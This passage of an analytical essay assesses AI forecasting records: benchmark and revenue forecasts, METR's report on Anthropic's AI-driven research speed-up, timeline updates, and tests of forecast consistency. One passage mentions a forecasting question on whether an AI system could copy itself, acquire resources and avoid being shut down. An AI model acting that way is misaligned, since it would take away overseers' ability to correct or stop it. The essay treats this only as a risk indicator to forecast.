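In the same post she made forecasts for the end of 2026. By early March she thought one of them, a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, was clearly too low. She expected Epoch AI's capability index to rise from 154 to 169. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September, so that forecast looks accurate or slightly low. Her forecast of $110 billion for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI will almost certainly be too low, given what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July.

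She also named ten tasks without an official score. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. In mid-August she published her grades on Planned Obsolescence (2026), and two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the grading. Of the easier tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, and could probably produce a simple visual novel. It was close to making a coherent four-minute film, but whether it could organise the birthday party was unclear. AI had not clearly done any of the harder tasks, but it had proved enough new theorems that she felt the task of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal had been "beaten in spirit".

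Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of successes alone doesn't show this. Her probabilities imply that AI would do five of the ten tasks by the end of December. At a steady rate, about three successes would have come by mid-August, and she counted three or four. Her conclusion depends on her sense of how much earlier than predicted each success came, which may well be accurate but is hard for others to check. She also warns that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

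In October 2026, Todd reviewed two sets of his own forecasts. The first came from a March 2025 article describing what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. About three of those forecasts were on track, and three or four had predicted progress that was too slow. He also scored five of his forecasts from the expert panel. Three were within his stated ranges so far, and the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. He had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

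He judges the heads of AI companies to be only slightly too optimistic, because what they promised within six months usually arrived in six to 18. That is more generous than his numbers support, since an event that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as promised. Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code was at least eight months late on the most generous reading, which puts it in the upper part of the six-to-18-month range. Someone planning a safeguard could cope with an error of that size, but an investor might not be able to.

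### Why the forecasts of scores were too low

Todd says he predicted slower progress than actually occurred because he trusted the older trend too much and thought about scores in plain percentage points. He says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

Relying on an older trend explains much of the recent error. The expert panel's spring 2026 forecast for METR's 80% time horizon implies a doubling time of seven months, which is almost exactly METR's older figure for the years since 2019 and much longer than its figure for 2024 onwards. The AI Digest respondents who extrapolated revenue growth of two or three times a year made a similar mistake. But relying on an older trend can't explain the errors of 2021 and 2022, because the faster trend had not yet begun.

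The annual rise in the Hypermind crowd's forecasts for MATH grew from six percentage points to 21. If the crowd had been thinking in plain percentage points, the rises would have been about equal, so thinking that way explains less of its error than one might expect. Converted to logits, the forecasts are close to a straight line, which is how a careful forecaster would have drawn them. But the line was far too shallow, with a gain of about 0.7 a year, when the actual gain in the first ten months was 2.6.

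This habit also can't explain the Cybench forecasts. Between 35% and 82%, the logit scale and ordinary percentages give similar answers, and respondents expected only about half of the improvement on either scale. Todd's FrontierMath forecasts don't fit the pattern either. He forecast 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Scores were already at least 24% when he joined the panel, so they would have had to rise slowly for more than a year and then by 16 points a year. He describes the panel forecasts as rushed, and haste may be the better explanation.

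The unfamiliarity of the tests is a more promising explanation for the early misses. When the contest opened, only a couple of models had results on MATH, so forecasters had no trend to extend. The scores were so low that nobody could tell whether the models were close to solving many of the problems. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at how scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. A forecaster who had checked a few such histories would at least have given a wider range.

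Respondents seem less likely to underestimate scores on familiar benchmarks. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard part of companies' announcements by December 2024, and underestimated the score on Cybench, which companies reported less often. But a new test doesn't always lead to a low forecast. FrontierMath was less than two months old when the survey opened, and the median forecast for it was almost exactly right.

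Several forecasts missed because people started from outdated figures. Superforecasters overlooked Minerva, and AI Digest respondents relied on an August revenue figure. Some of those who forecast low scores on SWE-bench Verified were still reasoning from 55% after o3 had raised the record to about 72%. When records jump this much, a figure only a few weeks old can be far off. Contest organisers could easily reduce the problem by updating the reference figures and letting people revise their answers.

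### How much weight the record can bear

AI did better than forecast on 14 of the 16 tests in the table, counting olympiad gold as one and METR's time horizon as another. If each result were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the forecast, 14 or more would beat the forecast about one time in 500. But the results are related, and MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath each appear twice. With the illustrative correlation of 0.2 between each pair, 16 results carry as much information as four independent ones, and four independent forecasts would all be too low by luck one time in 16. The evidence still favours a real tendency to forecast too low, but much less strongly than it would if the 16 results were independent.

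The people who answered weren't a random sample. Steinhardt suspects that experts who register a forecast are more accurate than those who only talk about AI informally. The AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Their success on test scores is therefore weak evidence of how AI researchers in general would have done. Their miss on revenue is more telling than a random sample's would be, because even people who expected very rapid progress underestimated revenue by half.

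Contest organisers choose benchmarks that AI companies are working on and where they expect progress. Companies also put effort into the tests that people watch. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than expected on only one benchmark, classifying deliberately altered images, which measures a system's robustness rather than the kind of ability that companies advertise. Forecasters might have proved too optimistic in a contest with more questions of that sort.

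Someone reviewing past forecasts can also pick the ones that make the best story. Todd set out to show that almost everyone had underestimated AI, and he wrote after 18 months of unusually fast progress. Prieto's study guards best against this problem because he analysed every question in the set that had a clear answer. It confirms that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated several other measures, though its data end in mid-2023. In an older series of 34 questions on the same website, he found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate.

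The Metaculus forecasts in his study were not very informative, regardless of the direction of any bias. About 70% of them beat a baseline forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. On the website's logarithmic score, where that baseline gets zero and higher is better, they averaged 0.7, compared with 2.2 for all the site's questions with numerical answers. Prize money did not close this gap. The questions in the study may have been harder or attracted less careful work.

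Sarma and colleagues want frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Cotra's forecasts and the expert panel's 2026 forecasts come due on 31 December 2026, and the AI Digest has run a new edition of its survey for 2026.

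## What short-range results can tell us about long-range forecasts

People apply short-range results to long-range forecasts in several ways. They trust the long-range views of whoever best forecast the last few years. They revise the odds of rapid progress based on how fast AI has recently improved. Or they check how much of a detailed scenario has come true to decide whether to believe the rest.

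### From a forecaster's record to her view of 2100

The 2022 tournament lets us test the first habit directly, because its participants also estimated various risks to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the people who had done better on the 38 resolved questions did not hold different views about those risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

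There are accurate forecasters on both sides of the argument over AI risk, so nobody can settle it simply by siding with the accurate ones.

It does not show that skill is useless at long range. If all 169 participants counted, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.15 to reach statistical significance. But 38 related questions are a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero:

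observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that comes from lasting differences in skill rather than luck. With a reliability of 25%, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as 0.15 and would go undetected in the tournament about half the time. The institute's result therefore rules out a strong link but not a moderate one.

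The mix of subjects could also have hidden a link between accuracy and views on AI risk, because expecting fast progress improved accuracy on the AI questions and reduced it on the climate technology ones. The two might correlate on the AI questions alone, but there were too few of those questions to tell.

Even a strong correlation would show only whether more accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower long-range estimates. Showing that they are right about 2100 would take a further argument, because forecasting next year's hydrogen price and forecasting the fate of humanity may require different skills. Finding no correlation would not rule out that skill carries over. If it did carry over and the average estimate were already about right, the best forecasters' estimates would have about the same average as everyone else's but vary less. Comparing the spread of estimates among more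 and less accurate participants would test for this.

The AI Digest survey supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports that respondents who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected this later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

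More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no, which both groups consider far more likely, would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1, so we would learn almost nothing about which group to trust.

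### From one result to a view of the future

Someone who is unsure how fast AI will progress can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a single result should change her beliefs. She multiplies the probability she gave each view beforehand by the chance of the result if that view is right, then scales the products so they add up to one. A hypothetical example of such a result is a sharp speed-up in test scores.

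| View of AI progress | Probability before | Chance of the result on this view | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.59 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.37 |
| Slow | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

The speed-up is 20 times as likely on the fast view as on the slow one. This single observation therefore raises the odds of the fast view from 2:3 to about 13:1, or from a probability of 40% to about 93%.

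Suppose she now considers the possibility that AI is improving fast on tests but will change the world slowly, because real jobs are harder to automate than test problems. She gives this view a probability of 0.2 and lowers the probability of the middle view by the same amount.

| View of AI progress | Probability before | Chance of the result on this view | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on tests and in the world | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
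| Fast on tests, slow in the world | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Slow | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Her probability of fast progress in the world now rises to 41% instead of 59%. The top two views are still equally likely, as they were at the start, because both predicted the speed-up equally well. Ten more speed-ups in test scores would leave almost no probability on the bottom two views, but she would still be split fifty-fifty between the top two. A short-range result can help decide between long-range views only if those views disagree about that result.

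### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is a real example of this. Cotra considers it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and records of how much employees used AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. The full report was about 100 pages long, according to Zvi. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether any findings depended on it.

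The main measurement, the 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Three unreleased models contribute to that figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says they finished training between July and October.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, redraws METR's chart and finds that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by a milder change of slope, also fits the data quite well.

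| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos plus a change of slope | 1.63 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The drop to 1.4 matters most for a forecast about AI in general. METR suggested two possible explanations for it, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam favours something close to the first, arguing that much of Anthropic's acceleration was the company catching up with the leaders. A company that is catching up can double its rate of progress for a while without the whole field doing so. Still, almost every version of the analysis shows some acceleration.

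### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a large role at the start. Rodriguez explains the reasoning that METR could publish, which is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not have kept it going for a year.

If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

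1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, she uses 2 to 3.
2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a speed-up that comes from labour alone requires the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times as much labour.
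3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. She therefore raises her estimate to about 10.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra notes that this closely matches her estimate. The match deserves little weight, since Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

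Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the second of Cotra's steps and METR's 80% along with it. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to *train* models. But a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has every reason to give them more compute for *experiments* as well. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

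software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

To double progress with labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by 2^(1/0.55), or 3.5. If experiment compute grows at the same rate as labour, doubling both is enough. Labour would then account for 55% of the doubling and compute for 45%, which would cut AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from its accounts. If extra chips were scarce or expensive, the company would have added fewer of them, and AI's share of the speed-up would be larger. One could reply that Anthropic added the compute because AI had made researchers more productive, in which case the speed-up would not have happened without AI and METR's figure may still be right. The cause of the speed-up still matters to a forecaster, because AI models can keep improving researchers'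 productivity without new data centres, whereas experiment compute cannot double every few months for long.

Naam cites a separate analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

### Which long-range views the report separates

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) weighs the METR report as evidence for two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI will soon do all AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until AI far surpasses people, which is known as an *intelligence explosion*. He takes the report as strong evidence for the first claim, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised, but as only moderate evidence for the second.

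An intelligence explosion needs a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. According to Davidson, the report shows that the start of this loop is much stronger than he had thought. He learned less from it about whether extra labour is useful when compute is limited. Some economists had predicted that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, and he thinks a doubling rules that out. He always found it more plausible that the shortage would take effect later, and people who hold that view also expected a doubling.

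Tadepalli's argument weakens even the part Davidson thinks is settled. If Anthropic expanded its experiment compute along with its labour, then the doubling did not come from labour alone, and the economists' prediction has not yet been properly tested.

Only part of the report is evidence against the view that AI is fast on tests but slow in the world. AECI mostly reflects tasks that a computer can check, so a faster rise in AECI is what that view predicts. METR's estimate that AI causes most of the acceleration is evidence against the view, because it concerns research at a real company. Someone who thinks AI is of little use outside tests should not have expected it. If such a finding were three times as likely under the "fast in the world" view, it would move the forecaster in the example from even odds to 3 to 1 in favor of that view.

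Because of the redactions, an outsider must also consider how likely METR would be to reach the same conclusion if that conclusion were wrong. METR's own team still disagreed about how to interpret the data, so a ratio well below 3 to 1 seems reasonable. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, which could help but would not be independent.

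How far a forecaster should move also depends on where she started. In the first of the two tables, a forecaster who already gave fast progress 80%, with 15% for middle and 5% for slow, would raise fast progress to 95%, a move of 15 points compared with 39 for the original forecaster. Zvi says his own change of mind was minor for this reason, and that people who made big revisions must have misjudged matters earlier. By his account, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic had already published a higher estimate, of at least 1.5, in September.

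### Keeping only the runs that matched

The AI Futures Project made one of the biggest revisions. Its AI Futures Model simulates progress in stages, from AI taking over coding, to acquiring "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run), to improving itself. Each forecaster enters a range of plausible values for each input. The model draws from those ranges many times, and each draw produces one possible future, called a run.

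The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, and the model needs an estimate of the *effective compute* (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) required to reach that milestone. Lifland and colleagues estimated this in August by extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates, but their overall forecasts still differed widely.

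| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

After METR published its report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026.

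They kept the model and its inputs, discarded every run that did not match the observed speed-up, and looked at what happened next in the remaining runs. This applies Bayes' rule by computer, since each run is a hypothesis about the future and the filter removes those whose predictions for the present were wrong.

They were mainly interested in the *superhuman AI researcher*, which is roughly AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. In the filtered runs, the median date for this milestone was February 2027, only three months after the report. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of the filtered runs. They compared these results with several simple extrapolations.

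| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Rising research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Levels of automation that Anthropic has published | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

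All of the project's forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028.

Filtering is sound if the model is roughly right, because it then identifies which of the model's futures we seem to be in. It can't show that the model is right. When the model gave a result less than a 4% chance, filtering relies on the model's rarest runs, and the result is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 70% confident in the model beforehand and gave the other 30% to explanations outside it, such as a one-time jump or an index that exaggerates. If she thinks those explanations would produce a reading like METR's 20% of the time, the model's share is 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028 and theirs is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Her confidence in the model should fall from 70% to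 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.06), or about 32%.

The filter also uses 1.7 as if it were certain. The same logarithmic calculation gives the following speed-ups due to AI on other readings of the evidence.

| Overall acceleration | AI's share | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 80% | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 80% | 1.3 |
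| 2 | 44% (Tadepalli's argument) | 1.4 |

A value between 1.2 and 1.4 would have surprised the model much less, and it would have kept many more of the slower runs.

In their defence, Lifland and colleagues, besides using the filter, looked for reasons why the model had been wrong, admitted that they had reached no strong conclusion, and invited corrections. Most of the simple extrapolations still point to 2027, even though they leave out any further acceleration from automation. But these methods are not independent, because several rely on figures from Anthropic, and the forecasters name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new dates. If the company's recent progress turns out to be unusual, several of the dates will be wrong together.

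Like other conditional forecasts, this one may go untested. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and the forecasters themselves now argue for a pause.

### What the pace of *AI 2027* implies

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and its forecasters have compared it with events since. In August 2026 they judged that reality was moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. If that pace holds, every later event arrives after a delay that grows with its distance from April 2025:

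actual date = April 2025 + (time from April 2025 to the scenario's date) / pace

At a pace of 75%, each year of the scenario takes 16 months.

| Pace | Event that the scenario places in mid-2027 | Event that it places at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | March 2028 | November 2028 |
| 70% | June 2028 | March 2029 |

A delay of less than a year on an event two and a half years away would be a small error for a long-range forecast, and it would not count much against the scenario's writers. One of them, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, described it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he thought there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly. Kokotajlo's median when the scenario came out was 2028, the same year the story would end at a pace of 75%.

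The early part of *AI 2027* largely continues trends that many people who reject its ending also expected to continue. Events up to mid-2026 could confirm those trends without providing much evidence about the later part, which depends on AI speeding up its own development. A scenario is also a chain of steps, each of which can fail. If a story has five steps and each has a 60% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has an 8% chance. After two steps have come true, the chance is still only 22%.

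The research speed-up is therefore the most relevant part of the scenario to check, and it appears to be ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 is five months early. The scenario reaches that level about 24 months after publication, but it took 19, which is roughly 125% of the scenario's pace.

On another measure, the scenario is far too fast. Naam says that the original *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. If that length doubles every four months, AI is over two years behind the scenario. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of task, since *AI 2027* used METR's kind and warned that real work might differ. A single percentage for the pace averages over these differences. The speed-up matters more to someone whose main concern is automated research, but it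 also has the widest error bars and the least public evidence.

### Questions that would change minds

Even if most short-range results don't help us choose between rival long-range views, forecasters can look for the ones that would. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for this called a *conditional tree*. An interviewer asks a specialist about a distant outcome, then asks which earlier events would most change her estimate of it, and which still earlier events would change her estimates of those. For each event, she gives the chance that it will happen and her estimate of the distant outcome if it does and if it doesn't.

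A forecaster's present long-range estimate must equal the average of the two estimates she would hold after learning the answer to a short-range question, weighted by the chance she gives each answer. Two hypothetical forecasters are considering whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 and whether a warning sign will appear by 2030. The worried one gives the warning sign a 40% chance, and the sceptic gives it 10%.

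| Chance of catastrophe | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If the warning sign appears | 35% | 4% | 31 points |
| If it doesn't | 10% | 0.7% | 9 points |

If the warning sign appears, the two forecasters end up further apart in percentage points, even though the sceptic has quadrupled her estimate. They move closer only if it doesn't appear. If we take the chance of the warning sign to be 25%, the average of their probabilities, the expected gap afterwards is just under 15 points, a little over a fifth smaller than before.

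The institute tested the method in *Conditional Trees* (2024), using interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. A small group of superforecasters then estimated how much the answers to the resulting questions would change their minds. On average, the questions for 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The gap reflects the weakness of the popular questions as much as the strength of the method. People write popular questions because they are interesting or easy to resolve, and hardly anyone checks whether the answer would change a belief about anything else.

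Real disagreements have proved much harder to close than the invented one. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups spent weeks looking for questions due by 2030 whose answers would change their views most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. Ten unrelated questions of that quality would still leave about 60% of the gap (0.95^10).

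Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what would happen then, and a test of AI's ability in 2030 would provide little evidence about that. Short-range evidence can be more useful for resolving disputes about when AI will reach some threshold than disputes about the consequences.

### Whether test gains carry over to real work

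Benchmark scores are a poor way to decide between Eli Lifland's and Ege Erdil's forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Lifland, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, had a median date of around 2031 when Epoch AI compared the two. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to their views on how well benchmarks indicate progress towards AGI, so two people could forecast the same scores for next year and still be decades apart on AGI.

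Test problems are tidier than real research, which favours Erdil's position. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, which METR built to resemble AI research, mostly has clean tasks with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while real research involves millions of lines of code. A system could master RE-Bench without being able to automate research. Epoch AI also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive as fast as forecasters with early dates predict, but more useful only as fast as those with late dates predict. OpenAI's figures for its own research agents fit that remark when the bar is 80% success. The Anthropic staff METR interviewed also said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working on its own.

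Lifland can accept that test tasks are tidier than real work. His argument requires only that an ability seen in tests reaches real work within a few years. Revenue is evidence for this, since customers pay for usefulness, and the AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2025 than even forecasters with early dates expected. METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic, if correct, is further evidence. AI assistance can also speed up development of the next model without being autonomous.

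The evidence so far doesn't settle whether either man is right. Revenue shows that AI is useful for something, but a company can earn a great deal from AI that speeds up programmers without coming close to replacing them. AI may also speed up a research team's work on raising test scores more than it speeds up the rest of the team's work.

A better question would be about a quantity for which the two views soon predict different values. One candidate is the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success. By the rough calculation from OpenAI's data, this was about 16 minutes in October 2026, up from 13 in March. If it starts to double every four months, as METR's time horizons have, it will reach about three hours by December 2027. If it keeps growing at its March-to-October rate, it will reach about 24 minutes. These forecasts differ by a factor of more than seven,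 so even a crude measurement could distinguish between them.

Someone who thinks that test gains barely carry over to work would struggle to explain a result of three hours, and someone who expects automated research in 2027 would struggle to explain one of 24 minutes. Both could explain a result of an hour. The question can also be resolved only if OpenAI keeps publishing the same figures, counted in the same way, and the company has already changed its method once since September.

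## Assessing long-range forecasts before their date

We may be able to answer that question from OpenAI's figures by the end of 2027, but nobody can grade a forecast for 2050 until that year. In the meantime, there are other ways to check a forecast, though it can pass all of them and still be wrong. A reader can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another and whether she revises them sensibly. Contest organisers can pay forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, or test a forecasting method on old questions whose answers they already know.

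### Probabilities that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by 2035, and a 20% chance that it will be able to do all programming by then. AI research includes programming, so the chance for programming can't be lower. If she answered 25% to both, the sum of her two Brier scores would be better (lower) whatever happens.

| What AI can do by 2035 | Answers of 30% and 20% | Answers of 25% and 25% |
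|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.13 | 0.125 |
| All programming, but not all research | 0.73 | 0.625 |
| Both | 1.13 | 1.125 |

If a forecaster gives contradictory probabilities, we know she has made a mistake before the forecast date arrives, because some consistent set of probabilities would get a better Brier score than hers in every possible outcome.

Other contradictions take a little arithmetic to find. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, a 10% chance of a catastrophe if it arrives by then, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Those answers imply a 5.5% overall chance of a catastrophe. If she says 15% when asked directly, at least one of her four answers is wrong.

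Some people's forecasts break even simple rules of consistency. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 1,479 people online ten questions. For each question, people gave the values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. These values should rise with the percentage, but 72 people broke this rule on at least two questions.

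Checking forecasts for contradictions works best on each person's answers separately. Suppose three people spread their probability over "by 2030", "2031 to 2040" and "later or never", and each puts 80% on a different period and 10% on each of the other two. Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the median for every period is 10%, so the three medians add up to only 30%. A contradiction between medians, such as the gap between AI Impacts' dates for tasks and occupations, therefore does not by itself show that individual respondents were inconsistent.

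In the AI Futures Project's newest forecasts, from November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such an AI could also do AI research, so anyone who gave 65% must give at least a 65% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the same date. Lifland and colleagues describe that milestone as likely in 2027, which is consistent with such a figure.

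The check doesn't show which answer to change. The forecaster who gave 30% for research and 20% for programming could lower the first or raise the second. Answers of 2% for both or 90% for both would be just as consistent.

### Revisions that should balance

A forecaster who expects her probability to be higher next month should raise it now. A rational forecaster's expected change is therefore zero, although the actual change may be large. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. On average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the fall in her uncertainty.

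Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and then learns the outcome has a movement of 0.8² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't. If 20% was the right probability, her average movement is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

Now take a forecaster who changes her mind four times.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 20% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
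| 20% to 60% | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 60% to 30% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 30% to 90% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.16 |

She moved more than four times as much as her gain in certainty would justify on average. For a single revision from *p* to *q*, the excess is

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The excess is positive when *q* is on the same side of *p* as 50%. In effect, the test measures whether people keep becoming confident and then retreating. It can't assess a revision that starts at 50%, because the excess is then always zero.

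A single path of forecasts proves little, since the forecaster may have received surprising news. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and continues until the answer is known has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests the true limit is nearer 1.31. If the event happens, the forecaster's last step from 90% to 100% brings her total to 0.71, well within both limits.

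We cannot tell from a single series of forecasts that the forecaster revised too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, and total movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, stays close to zero. Someone who slightly lowers her probability of human-level AI by 2050 after every uneventful year could be in the same position.

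The test becomes useful when applied to many forecast paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty warranted. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal.

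An average can hide errors that offset each other. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI closely could overreact to each week's announcements, underreact to a major finding, and still pass a test based on the average.

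Long-range forecasts also change too slowly to provide much data. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test until the total movement in the data reaches at least 3. If a forecaster changes her probability for 2050 by five percentage points at a time, each revision adds 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, so she would need 1,200 revisions to reach that total. A forecaster who never changes her probability passes automatically, because both quantities the test compares are zero.

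The test also does not apply directly to median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and expects to learn next year which it will be. Her median is 2030, and it will either stay there or jump to 2060. She should therefore expect it to move 12 years later on average, even though she is rational. Medians also drift later when time passes without the event, as they did for Metaculus' "weakly general AI" forecast.

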